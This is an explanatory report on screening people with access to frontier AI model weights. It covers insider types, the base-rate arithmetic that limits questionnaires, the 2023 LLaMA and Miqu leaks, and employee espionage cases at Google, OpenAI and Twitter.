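# Screening for insider threats to AI model weights, and the limits of questionnaires

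## What screening for access to model weights has to achieve

Screening, or vetting, means checking people before they get access to something sensitive or while they have it. Banks, nuclear operators and intelligence services have done this for decades, and developers of advanced AI now face the same task. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) are computer files that contain most of what a thief would want, and many employees need those files for ordinary work.

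Much vetting starts with a form on which the applicant lists past jobs, foreign contacts, debts and memberships, and sometimes beliefs and motives. Questionnaire-based vetting relies mainly on these answers. Affiliation-based vetting judges a person by nationality, employer, organisation, associates or professed beliefs, whether or not the person supplied that information. The number of harmful people either method can find depends heavily on when they turn harmful and how rare they are. One can estimate both factors, at least roughly, before looking at any particular form.

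### Model weights and the people who can reach them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Sella Nevo, who directs a security research centre at RAND, an American research institute. Nevo's first argument for guarding the weights is that a thief who has them avoids the expense of training, along with the data collection and the engineering. Training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, while running a language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) at the time. The thief still needs some hardware, some skill and perhaps details of the model's architecture, but Nevo regards these as minor compared with producing the weights.

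A thief needs only one copy of the weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The developer's other safeguards also stop working, because monitoring of customers' use does not cover a model running on someone else's machines, and further training can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Nevo concedes that a stolen model loses some competitive value as better ones appear, though it might still give the thief years of advantage. Newer releases do not stop anyone from using the stolen model to cause serious harm.

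Several groups of staff can typically access the weights. Researchers load them to run experiments. Infrastructure engineers maintain the storage and computing clusters, and contractors may hold administrative rights over the same machines. Executives seldom handle the weights, but they can approve access for others or press for exceptions. *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a training series from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), recommends assessing these roles before assessing the people who fill them. Its worked example is a system administrator with access to all research data who copies a sensitive project to a personal device to sell to a competitor.

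The number of people with access matters as much as their trustworthiness. Nevo asks his listeners to imagine a chief executive with 50 employees, each of whom the executive trusts at 98% not to steal the weights. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the 50 people act independently, but it is hard to dispute that the risk rises with the number of people who have access. In announcing a study that also proposed five Security Levels for protecting weights, RAND (2024) advised developers to keep all copies on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people authorised to access them and run insider threat programmes. None of these measures was widely used at the time, although RAND judged all of them feasible within a year.

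### Four kinds of insider

Official definitions of "insider" differ, so any count of insiders depends on which one is used. *Reducing Insider Risk*, from NPSA's predecessor, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. NPSA now uses the word for anyone who has or once had authorised access, harmless or not. The wider definition suits screening better, because screeners are trying to find the few harmful people among everyone with access. Insider risk is then the chance that someone in that group causes harm through their access, on purpose or by accident.

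Some harmful insiders are already loyal to an attacker when they apply. A well-resourced organisation can train an exceptionally good candidate and send them to the company. Nevo's historical example is Kim Philby, whom the Soviets recruited as a young man and steered towards the most sensitive parts of the British state. Nevo thinks few organisations would go to this trouble, and says nobody has a good idea of how often it happens.

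Other insiders join in good faith and someone recruits them later. In Nevo's account, recruiters usually build a story around what the employee already believes. This is cleverer than the approach employers tend to picture, in which a stranger offers millions for a betrayal and a decent employee refuses. A recruiter might tell an engineer who wants AI to be open to everyone that the weights will go to an organisation with that aim, or tell a colleague who thinks AI is moving too fast that a leak would remove the financial incentive to race. The recruiter may begin by asking for small favours that break minor rules, then use those breaches as blackmail. Some states also threaten employees' relatives.

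The categories overlap in practice. Ana Montes held a clerical job at the US Department of Justice and openly criticised US policy in Central America when Cuban intelligence approached her. She agreed to spy out of conviction and passed secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001. She began as an employee recruited by outsiders, then became a plant when a US intelligence agency hired her. Screening for her political views might have excluded her, but also many harmless people who shared them.

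A self-initiated insider has no handler and acts when they see an opportunity, whether for money, revenge, notoriety or a cause. NPSA reports disaffection in many of the cases it has studied, sometimes as the main reason for the act and sometimes as disengagement. It attributes part of this disaffection to managers who left grievances unresolved.

Careless insiders intend no harm. CPNI includes in this group people who do not know the rules and people who knowingly break them to get urgent work done. Nevo mentions employees who find a USB stick in the car park and plug it in to see whose it is. Questions about loyalty would not identify careless insiders, because they are loyal.

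### When insiders turn: the CPNI study

CPNI's Insider Data Collection Study (2013) reviewed cases from the UK and overseas to find out how and why each one happened and what could have prevented it. According to the figures usually quoted from the study, about 6% of cases involved people who deliberately joined to do harm, and about three quarters were self-initiated. The remaining cases, roughly a fifth, involved recruitment by outsiders or fit none of these categories. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI systems, likewise states that most known human insiders became active after joining and that infiltration is less common.

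These proportions come from discovered cases, and a well-trained plant is presumably harder to discover than a resentful clerk, so the true share of infiltrators could be higher. The cases also range from fraud to sabotage, and a count of cases is a poor guide to the damage done. Martin and Mercer consider insiders most dangerous when a capable outside actor, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them, and a frontier AI developer probably attracts more attention from such actors than the average employer does. Hiring has also changed since 2013. SC Magazine UK quotes an industry commentator who counts hundreds of documented examples of North Korean operatives posing as remote workers to get jobs, some at cybersecurity companies. For an AI developer hiring remotely in 2026, 6% may well be too low.

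Even so, a check at hiring has little to detect in most of these cases. It can catch someone who applies under a false identity, or whose work history a former employer contradicts. But an applicant who first thinks of stealing three years later can answer every question truthfully. Dark Reading's *Data Security*, summarising an industry report on breaches in 2013, noted that in more than 70% of intellectual property thefts the insider took the information within 30 days of announcing their resignation. More than half of the insiders who sabotaged computer systems were former employees who got back in through hidden entry points or through accounts that nobody had disabled, which better screening of applicants would have done little to fix.

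Some prediction is possible. NPSA describes a pathway in which personal predispositions combine with stress, concerning behaviour follows, and the employer's response often makes matters worse. Predispositions exist at hiring, so a check could in principle detect them, but the rest of the pathway comes later.

### What a screener can use as evidence

Self-report is cheap and covers things that no database holds, such as motives, but the applicant controls the answers. A form is much stronger when it leads the screener to other evidence. If the applicant names an employer, for example, the screener can call the employer and detect a false answer. NPSA lists a test of character among the aims of screening, by which it means finding out whether an applicant has concealed important information. That test works for a past conviction, but the screener has nothing to compare with an answer about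 future intentions.

Affiliation is usually easier to verify than motive. A screener can check a passport or a list of past employers, but these show a person's ties to a group, and the screener has to infer the individual's conduct from them.

Ordinary pre-employment checks rely mostly on records. The UK's Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which civil servants, members of the armed forces and government contractors must all meet, requires proof of identity and address, the right to work, five years of career references and a check for unspent criminal convictions, with a credit check if necessary. NPSA illustrates the value of records with cases of people who got through after lying about their past, which a screener can check. One person registered as a doctor in the UK in 1995 using a New Zealand medical degree that did not exist, and was found out only after a conviction for fraud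 and theft in 2018. A Premier League football club sacked its new communications director within 13 days for inventing a first-class Cambridge degree and forging a reference.

Tests, such as polygraph examinations and personality inventories, try to measure honesty or temperament directly. The remaining source of evidence is conduct after hiring, the only source that can reveal a change of loyalty. This evidence comes from access logs, audits, colleagues' concerns and repeated record checks, which are called continuous vetting when automated. Employers often have this evidence and fail to use it. According to NPSA's *Monitoring and Assessment*, some organisations in the CPNI study did not regularly use their own audits, and in others one department knew about troubling behaviour and did not tell the rest, which let insiders act or continue for longer. Nevo similarly says that somebody usually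 suspects something, and that much depends on whether they report it.

### The arithmetic of rare insiders

Case studies start with known insiders and look back for shared features, so they can show how common a feature is among insiders. A screener needs to know what share of people with the feature are insiders, which can be a very different figure. Whitty (2018), in *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat*, examined 99 insider attacks in the UK by interviewing investigators, managers and coworkers. She found several pathways, with types including "the show off", "the career criminal" and "the addict" as well as the disgruntled employee. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, a paper from the US Intelligence and National Security Alliance, describes a cluster of narcissistic and antisocial traits as the most prevalent type in studies of people who commit espionage, but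 adds that these traits relatively rarely lead anyone to a malicious act.

Four terms make the problem precise. The base rate is the share of the screened group who are, or will become, harmful insiders. A false positive is a harmless person whom the check flags, and a false negative is a harmful insider whom the check passes. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in fact harmful. If b is the base rate, s the share of harmful insiders whom the check flags, and f the share of harmless people whom it flags, then:

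positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

In an invented example, 2,000 people at a company have some form of access to the weights, and 4 of them are harmful insiders. That base rate of 0.2% is a tenth of the 2% implied by Nevo's figure of 98% trust. The screening check flags 80% of the harmful insiders and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, which would be respectable for any test of intentions.

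| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Harmless | 199.6 | 1,796.4 | 1,996 |
| Total | 202.8 | 1,797.2 | 2,000 |

The check flags about 203 people, of whom about 3 are harmful, so its positive predictive value is 1.6% (3.2 / 202.8). It flags roughly 62 harmless people for every harmful one, and on average it misses nearly one harmful insider.

Making the check more sensitive barely changes the predictive value. Even if the check flagged all 4 harmful insiders, the value would rise only to about 2%, because nearly everyone flagged is harmless. Lowering the false positive rate matters more. For half of the flagged people to be harmful, the check could wrongly flag only about 3 of the 1,996 harmless employees, or 0.16% of them. A higher base rate also raises the predictive value. With 40 harmful insiders instead of 4, it would be 14% for the same check.

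The example also assumes, generously, that all 4 harmful insiders are detectable on the day of the check. Suppose instead that the check takes place at hiring, when only 6% of harmful insiders already have a harmful purpose (the infiltrators) and the rest look like any other applicant. The check still flags 80% of the infiltrators, but it flags the rest at the same 10% rate as harmless applicants. The expected number of harmful people flagged drops from 3.2 to about 0.6, and the predictive value drops to just under 0.3%, compared with 0.2% for picking names at random. This calculation is pessimistic, since some people who turn later do have a history that a good screener would notice. If half of the harmful insiders were infiltrators, the predictive value would be 0.9%.

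### Refusal or a closer look

Whether a predictive value of 1.6% is useful depends on what the company does with the people it flags. If it refuses them all access, it turns away or removes about 200 harmless people, a tenth of its workforce with access, to stop 3 harmful ones. It also can't learn which refusals were mistakes, because it never finds out how those people would have behaved.

If a flag leads to a closer look, the same check can guide where investigators focus their effort. One flagged person in 63 is harmful, compared with one in 500 before the check and about one in 2,250 among those who passed. Suppose investigators then examine all 203 flagged people using different evidence, such as interviews with former colleagues and access logs, and that this second stage identifies 80% of the harmful people among them and wrongly implicates 5% of the harmless. About 2.6 harmful and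 10 harmless people remain, which raises the predictive value to around 20%. That is far too low for automatic refusal but a reasonable basis for adjudication, the decision on whether a person may have access, made after gathering the facts.

The gain depends on the second stage using evidence that the first did not, because asking the same person the same questions again would mostly reproduce the original errors. At an assumed 20 hours per person, the 203 reviews would take about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of one investigator's time. The second stage also wrongly clears some harmful people. The two stages together catch 64% of them, compared with 80% for the first alone, so on average 1.4 of the original 4 keep their access, and a single person could do the harm by copying the weights once.

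Cutting access from 2,000 people to 200, without any screening, would leave an expected 0.4 harmful insiders with access if they were spread evenly through the company. They probably would not be, because an infiltrator will aim for roles with access to the weights, and someone recruiting insiders will look for people in those roles. A slow and expensive check is easiest to justify for those 200 people.

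## Meta's application form for LLaMA and the leak of its weights in 2023

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its new language model, LLaMA, to people outside the company whom it chose through an application form. About a week later, the weights leaked and anyone could download them. The approved applicants were insiders in the broad sense because they had authorised access to the weights. As far as is publicly known, the form was the main check on them.

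### The announcement and the form

Meta announced LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) on 24 February 2023. Its four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model's weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) stated that the licence was noncommercial and that Meta would decide on access "on a case-by-case basis". Academic researchers, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government, civil society or academic organisations could apply from anywhere in the world.

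Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions in *LLaMA*, Meta's code repository for the model, applicants whom Meta approved received an email with a signed link, a web address that itself authorised the download. Meta's staff described this arrangement inconsistently. On launch day, Guillaume Lample, one of the model's developers, wrote that the weights were "open and available", in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023).

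The announcement did not list the form's questions. The best guide to them is Meta's procedure for OPT-175B, a language model it had shared with researchers in 2022, because a Meta spokesperson later called the LLaMA release consistent with how the company had shared earlier models. For OPT-175B, Meta (2022) gave priority to applicants who linked to their publications, had an email address at a university or industry laboratory, and described their intended research in detail. Staff also checked each request by hand for consistency and accuracy. By July 2022, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had applied, and Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries. These figures suggest that the review was more than a formality, but they do not give a refusal rate, because Meta was admitting people gradually.

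The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had over 100,000 requests for access. It is not publicly known how many of the 4,000 had the files when the weights leaked.

### The leak

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also share pieces of the file with one another, so it can keep spreading without a central copy. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, had compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that someone also proposed adding the torrent link to LLaMA's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a joke mocking the application process.

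The most detailed public evidence about the source comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped to distribute the model. In an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn, Presser said he had started downloading the torrent when he found a working Meta download link among its files. He believed Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had included it by mistake. Presser publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then put his own copy of the model online.

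Presser concluded that an approved applicant had leaked the model, and that Meta could probably identify that person by checking the link against its list. That seems the most likely explanation. But the link would identify only the account that received it, and the recipient might have forwarded the email, lost control of the inbox or applied under someone else's name. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the origin of the leak, and nobody appears to have publicly identified the leaker.

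A Meta spokesperson told Vice for its article *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could refer to false applications or to people sharing the files after approval. The spokesperson defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also sent takedown requests alleging copyright infringement, and GitHub notified at least one user of such a request. Meta could remove some public copies this way, but not the ones already on people's own machines.

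### What Meta could learn from an application

If Meta handled LLaMA as it had handled OPT-175B, its reviewers could learn a fair amount about who an applicant was. A publication record is hard to invent, and an institutional email address shows that the applicant controls an account at that institution. Such checks probably excluded many people with no research purpose. They may also have deterred some approved applicants from leaking the weights, since a researcher caught doing so could lose their reputation or their laboratory's access to later models.

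Nothing on the form measures whether an applicant will pass on the weights. The question about intended use comes closest, but an applicant could answer it truthfully and still leak them. For example, someone could propose a study of bias in language models, carry it out, and also give the weights to a friend.

Experienced researchers can also believe strongly in sharing. Presser had built a training dataset and helped to start EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. He called the leak fortunate for the world and expected its benefits to outweigh its harms by at least ten to one. There is no sign that he was the original leaker, and he might have struggled to get approval without an institutional address. But many people with university posts hold similar views about openness, and checking their publications would not identify those willing to break a licence.

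The temptation to leak also depends on the model. Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public. If so, OPT-175B had gone roughly ten months without a public leak under a similar procedure. LLaMA was more attractive to share because, by Meta's account, its 13-billion-parameter version beat the much larger OPT on most benchmarks and could run on a single high-end graphics processor. The lack of a public OPT-175B leak may therefore have been weak evidence that the procedure would work for LLaMA.

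### How risk grows with the number of recipients

Nevo's calculation for a company with 50 employees works for any number of recipients. If each of n recipients independently has the same chance p of leaking the weights, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 recipients has a 0.5% chance of leaking the files, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 99.3%, even though 995 of the recipients would be expected to keep the files to themselves. The 0.5% is an assumption, so the calculation should also be run with lower rates.

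| Recipients | Each leaks with chance 0.5% | Each leaks with chance 0.1% | Each leaks with chance 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 4,000 | Over 99.9% | 98.2% | 33.0% |

Better vetting moves the developer to the right in this table. A check that cut each recipient's risk of leaking the weights from 0.5% to 0.1% would be very good by the standards of the screening arithmetic for rare insiders, but with 1,000 recipients a leak would still be more likely than not. To hold the overall risk to 10%, each recipient's risk would have to be about 1 in 9,500, and no questionnaire could plausibly show that a stranger meets that standard.

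The risk of a leak depends, to a close approximation, on the expected number of leaks, n × p, where n is the number of recipients and p is the probability that any one of them leaks the weights. Halving n therefore reduces the risk about as much as halving p. A developer can count recipients but has no way to observe p.

There are two reasons to treat the 99.3% with caution. First, recipients are not fully independent, since colleagues influence one another and a public campaign to free a model could tempt many of them at once. Second, p is uncertain, which can lower the figure a good deal. Suppose it is equally likely that all recipients have a 0.01% chance of leaking the weights or that all have a 0.99% chance. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 people falls to about 55%, because a leak is unlikely if each person's chance is 0.01%.

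OPT-175B is weak evidence that 0.5% is too high, at least for a less desirable model. If each of the 668 approved entities had leaked with that probability, the chance of no leak would have been about 3.5%. One leak among LLaMA's 4,000 recipients works out at 0.025% each, but the count would probably have stopped at one whatever the true rate was, because nobody else had much reason to leak the files once they were public.

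### A customer's employee leaks a Mistral model

Early in 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan, and users suspected that it came from Mistral, a French AI developer. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed this in a statement quoted by VentureBeat and attributed the leak to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The file was a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save space. It also carried a watermark, which helps the owner recognise a copy. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 and regarded it as old, but The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early community tests.

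This is the company's account, and Mensch did not name the employee or the customer. If it is accurate, Mistral had kept its list of recipients short, since Mensch described "a few selected customers". But a developer that selects a company learns little about each person there who can open the file. Suppose a developer approves five customers, and each gives 40 engineers access. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the risk of a leak is 2.5% when the five customers are counted as the recipients, and 63% when the 200 engineers are. The same problem probably applied when Meta approved whole universities and laboratories for OPT-175B.

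"Over-enthusiastic" also suggests a person who admired the model and wanted others to have it. Questions about hostile intent or debts would be unlikely to identify such a person. A watermark might help trace the copy afterwards, as Meta's individual links might have, and the prospect of being traced could deter some people.

### The dispute over wide access

Meta justified sharing LLaMA by arguing that few researchers could afford to train or run large models, so most could not study why these models produce biased, toxic or false text, or test fixes. Smaller models would let more people do this work. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, had made a similar case for OPT-175B, telling IEEE Spectrum that she expected researchers to "pull it apart" to find its flaws.

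Meta also had a commercial reason to release LLaMA. According to The New York Times, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that open code would attract outside developers and help Meta catch up with its competitors. The company's legal and policy teams had resisted the release, warning that powerful technology could reach people with bad intentions and that Meta would take the blame.

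After the leak, some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. The Verge quoted Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who pointed out that the predicted wave of malicious use had not yet produced documented cases. Di Ferrante thought open models would help to prevent a monopoly. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, however, expected personalised spam and phishing and called open release "a terrible idea". Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, objected to the leak because she thought ignoring the conditions of a release made in good faith would damage trust between companies and academics and make future releases harder.

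Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, criticized the vetting in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) contains the full letter and a summary that says the vetting and safeguards appeared "minimal". The senators argued that Meta should have known the model would spread widely, and that the company appeared not to have meaningfully assessed that risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and what had been in place to stop them from passing the weights on.

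Since the senators had to ask about the criteria, they were judging the vetting mainly by its result. They made a stronger point about design when they asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API (an interface for sending queries to a model that stays on the developer's machines) or in a restricted environment run by Meta. Either would have removed the need to trust every recipient with a copy. The senators acknowledged, however, that having the full model allows kinds of research and testing that closed systems do not readily permit.

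Three months after the leak, they could cite only modest harms, including automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also complained that LLaMA would write a fraudulent plea for money that ChatGPT refused to write, but vetting applicants could not have fixed that defect. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

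### Meta's release policy since 2023

Meta responded to the leak by making its next model more open. On 18 July 2023 it released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. According to LeCun's account in Fortune (2024), Zuckerberg made the final decision after consulting people on every side of the question. Companies could now get the weights as easily as academics could. A similar leak would have made little difference, because almost anyone could get a copy legitimately.

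Meta kept a form, but its purpose seems to have changed. By June 2026, Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models* had fields for legal name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title, but none for publications or intended research. These details would help Meta establish who is accepting its licence and where they are, but they are even less useful than the earlier criteria for predicting what someone will do with the weights. Meta still refuses some applicants. In *Got rejected because I didn't fill the Affiliation field*, AdirTuval, a student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reported being turned down for academic use of a Llama model and suspected that the blank field was the reason. This is one person's guess, but a blank field would be an odd reason to reject a harmless applicant.

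The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reported that in June 2023 Zuckerberg said the policy of openness would need rethinking if AI reached superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of humans. By August 2026 Meta was offering an API, the kind of access the senators had asked about. The developer site that hosts Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* listed the API alongside Llama 3 and 4 and a newer model family called Muse. Meta also invited researchers and government agencies to send detailed requests for uses of Llama that its licence prohibits.

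## Employees accused or convicted of spying on AI and technology companies

Meta knew its LLaMA applicants through a form and whatever its staff could look up. An employer can learn far more about an engineer it interviews, pays and sees at work. Yet employees of Google, OpenAI, Twitter and xAI have been accused of taking or intercepting confidential information, and two of them have been convicted. The cases concern chip designs, recorded conversations, users' private data and company files, and none is a proven theft of frontier model weights. They still matter for protecting weights because the accused had all passed their employers' hiring process before the alleged misconduct.

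### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google. He became a permanent resident in 2021. His job gave him access to confidential details of the data centres where Google trains large AI models.

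NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports prosecutors' allegations that Ding uploaded Google files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022, roughly three years after he joined, until 2 May 2023. They also alleged that he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving the company. Prosecutors' counts of the files range from more than 500 to more than 1,000. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) says the files contained designs for Google's own AI chips, details of its other processors and networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A competitor could use such documents to build machines for training models, but they do not include a trained model.

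Over the same period, Ding became involved with two companies in China. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, an early-stage company, and by the end of that year he was joining its investor meetings. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Prosecutors said that he told Google about neither company, and that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge several times so that he would appear to be at the office.

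A form in 2019 could have recorded Ding's nationality, education and past employers, but not his role at Rongshu, which came three years later, or at Zhisuan, which did not yet exist. If Google had asked about outside employment on his first day, he might well have truthfully answered "none". If it had asked again in 2023, he would have had to disclose the roles or lie about them, and an investigator could have checked his answer against business records and investor documents. Because Ding was already hiding the roles, asking again would have helped only if somebody had done that check.

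The evidence against Ding came from his conduct. The files left Google's network for an account on Google's own cloud service, so the company was better placed than most to notice. An alert on confidential files going to personal accounts would have had nearly a year to detect the transfers. Closer monitoring of departing staff might have caught the download in December 2023, but by then the files had been outside Google's control for at least seven months. Monitoring can also mislead, as it did when an intern helped Ding make the badge records show him somewhere he was not.

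In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on all seven espionage counts and upheld the trade-secret convictions. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing his conviction and that the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

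Prosecutors had an 11-day trial to show why Ding took the files. Their evidence included his company documents and his application, in late 2023, to a Chinese government programme for recruiting overseas experts. Chhabria still granted the acquittal, ruling that no rational jury could find beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". An employer deciding on access does not need proof to a criminal standard. But if so much evidence left Ding's purpose in doubt, Google would have learned very little by asking him about his motives in 2019.

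In October 2026, after the ruling, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint said a court had convicted Ding of giving the material to China, which overstates the convictions that remain.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

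The alleged conduct seems to have begun about 14 months after he joined. A grand jury indicted him on 27 October over alleged conduct from about 28 September to 5 October, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. In a court filing on 23 November, prosecutors said his personal computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also said he had sorted the files by date and content and appeared to have uploaded some to a file-sharing service, and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a proposed partnership.

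Staff found the recorder when they searched the room, and other evidence led OpenAI to a suspect. The complaint describes camera footage of Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to use. Prosecutors also cite searches in an internal tool about where the company's leaders met. OpenAI installed a camera in the room. According to ANI, Alfozan entered on 5 October and inspected the area where staff had found the recorder. Security staff then searched an unattended bag and found his identification and a second recorder. OpenAI has said it used its own AI to identify him, but has not explained in detail what the AI contributed. None of this evidence depended on what he said when he applied for the job.

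A hiring check could have revealed a good deal about the accused man's background, most of it public. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* reports that he has a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a master's from Berkeley, worked as an engineer at Meta for five years, and has been a permanent US resident since 2020. His online profile also listed a role at a venture capital firm in Riyadh. In a recent podcast, he said he hoped to build expertise in the United States before returning to Saudi Arabia, and that the Saudi crown prince had advised him to do so in 2016.

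So a form asking about foreign ties might well have received full and honest answers, but they would have been hard to interpret. Plenty of engineers at AI companies invest in their home countries or plan to go back, and OpenAI could hardly treat each of them as a suspect. It also could not compare Alfozan with similar colleagues, because he was the company's only Saudi employee, according to a Financial Times story relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

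If the allegations are accurate, his contacts during the job would have been more informative. Prosecutors say he was in touch with officials of the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, in August and September 2026. They also say he repeatedly used an OpenAI tool to look for details of the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, a member of the Saudi royal family also tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. An employer could require staff to report approaches like these and compare the reports with other evidence. Contact with the ministry was not suspicious in itself, since OpenAI received ministry officials at its offices on 9 September.

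Alfozan's lawyers dispute that he was a spy and have portrayed him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. William Pernik, his first lawyer, told The National that the allegations were out of character and that a person's birthplace "is not evidence of anything" (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). Prosecutors had pointed to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for Alfozan and two relatives, but Pernik said the trip was already booked. In November the defence argued that Alfozan had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had given investigators access to his phone.

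The government's statements about the case have been mixed. On the day prosecutors unsealed the complaint, the director of national intelligence linked the arrest to "foreign threats". But The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that in November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. About a week later, one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The prosecutors' statements may be compatible, since Alfozan could have had the material without stealing it, but they leave the seriousness of the case unclear.

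Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on 24 November on a $1 million bond with electronic monitoring. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody because of his connections to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the court would hear the request on 3 December. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, set the trial for 20 January 2027. The defence plans to seek a delay.

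OpenAI said in October that it had so far found no sign that Alfozan had improperly opened or taken customer data, source code or model weights. Prosecutors later made larger claims about recordings of what people said in meetings. Restricting access to the weight files does not protect conversations, and a conversation about technical progress or security could be valuable to someone planning a theft.

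### Two Twitter employees and Saudi Arabia

Prosecutors brought a clearer case of spying against two former Twitter employees, whom they accused of working for Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo was a US citizen. His co-defendant, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi citizen who, according to The New Arab, fled to Saudi Arabia in 2015 before prosecutors could bring him to court. A rule based on nationality might have excluded Alzabarah, but it would have allowed Abouammo.

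Checking police records would probably have helped no more than checking nationality. Abouammo had lived in the US for about 20 years when US agents arrested him in November 2019. Courthouse News reported that the judge who agreed to release him cited his lack of a criminal record. At his trial in 2022, prosecutors said he had passed on private information about Twitter users linked to criticism of Saudi Arabia for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him, and the court sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

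Abouammo sold information he got through his job, so a financial check at hiring would have been too early to find the payments. A later review might have found them, if he had kept the money where a reviewer would look. Twitter could also have asked why an employee was opening the accounts of a government's critics. Employees in support or partnerships roles can have legitimate reasons to open some accounts, so a reviewer would have to compare each lookup with the employee's work.

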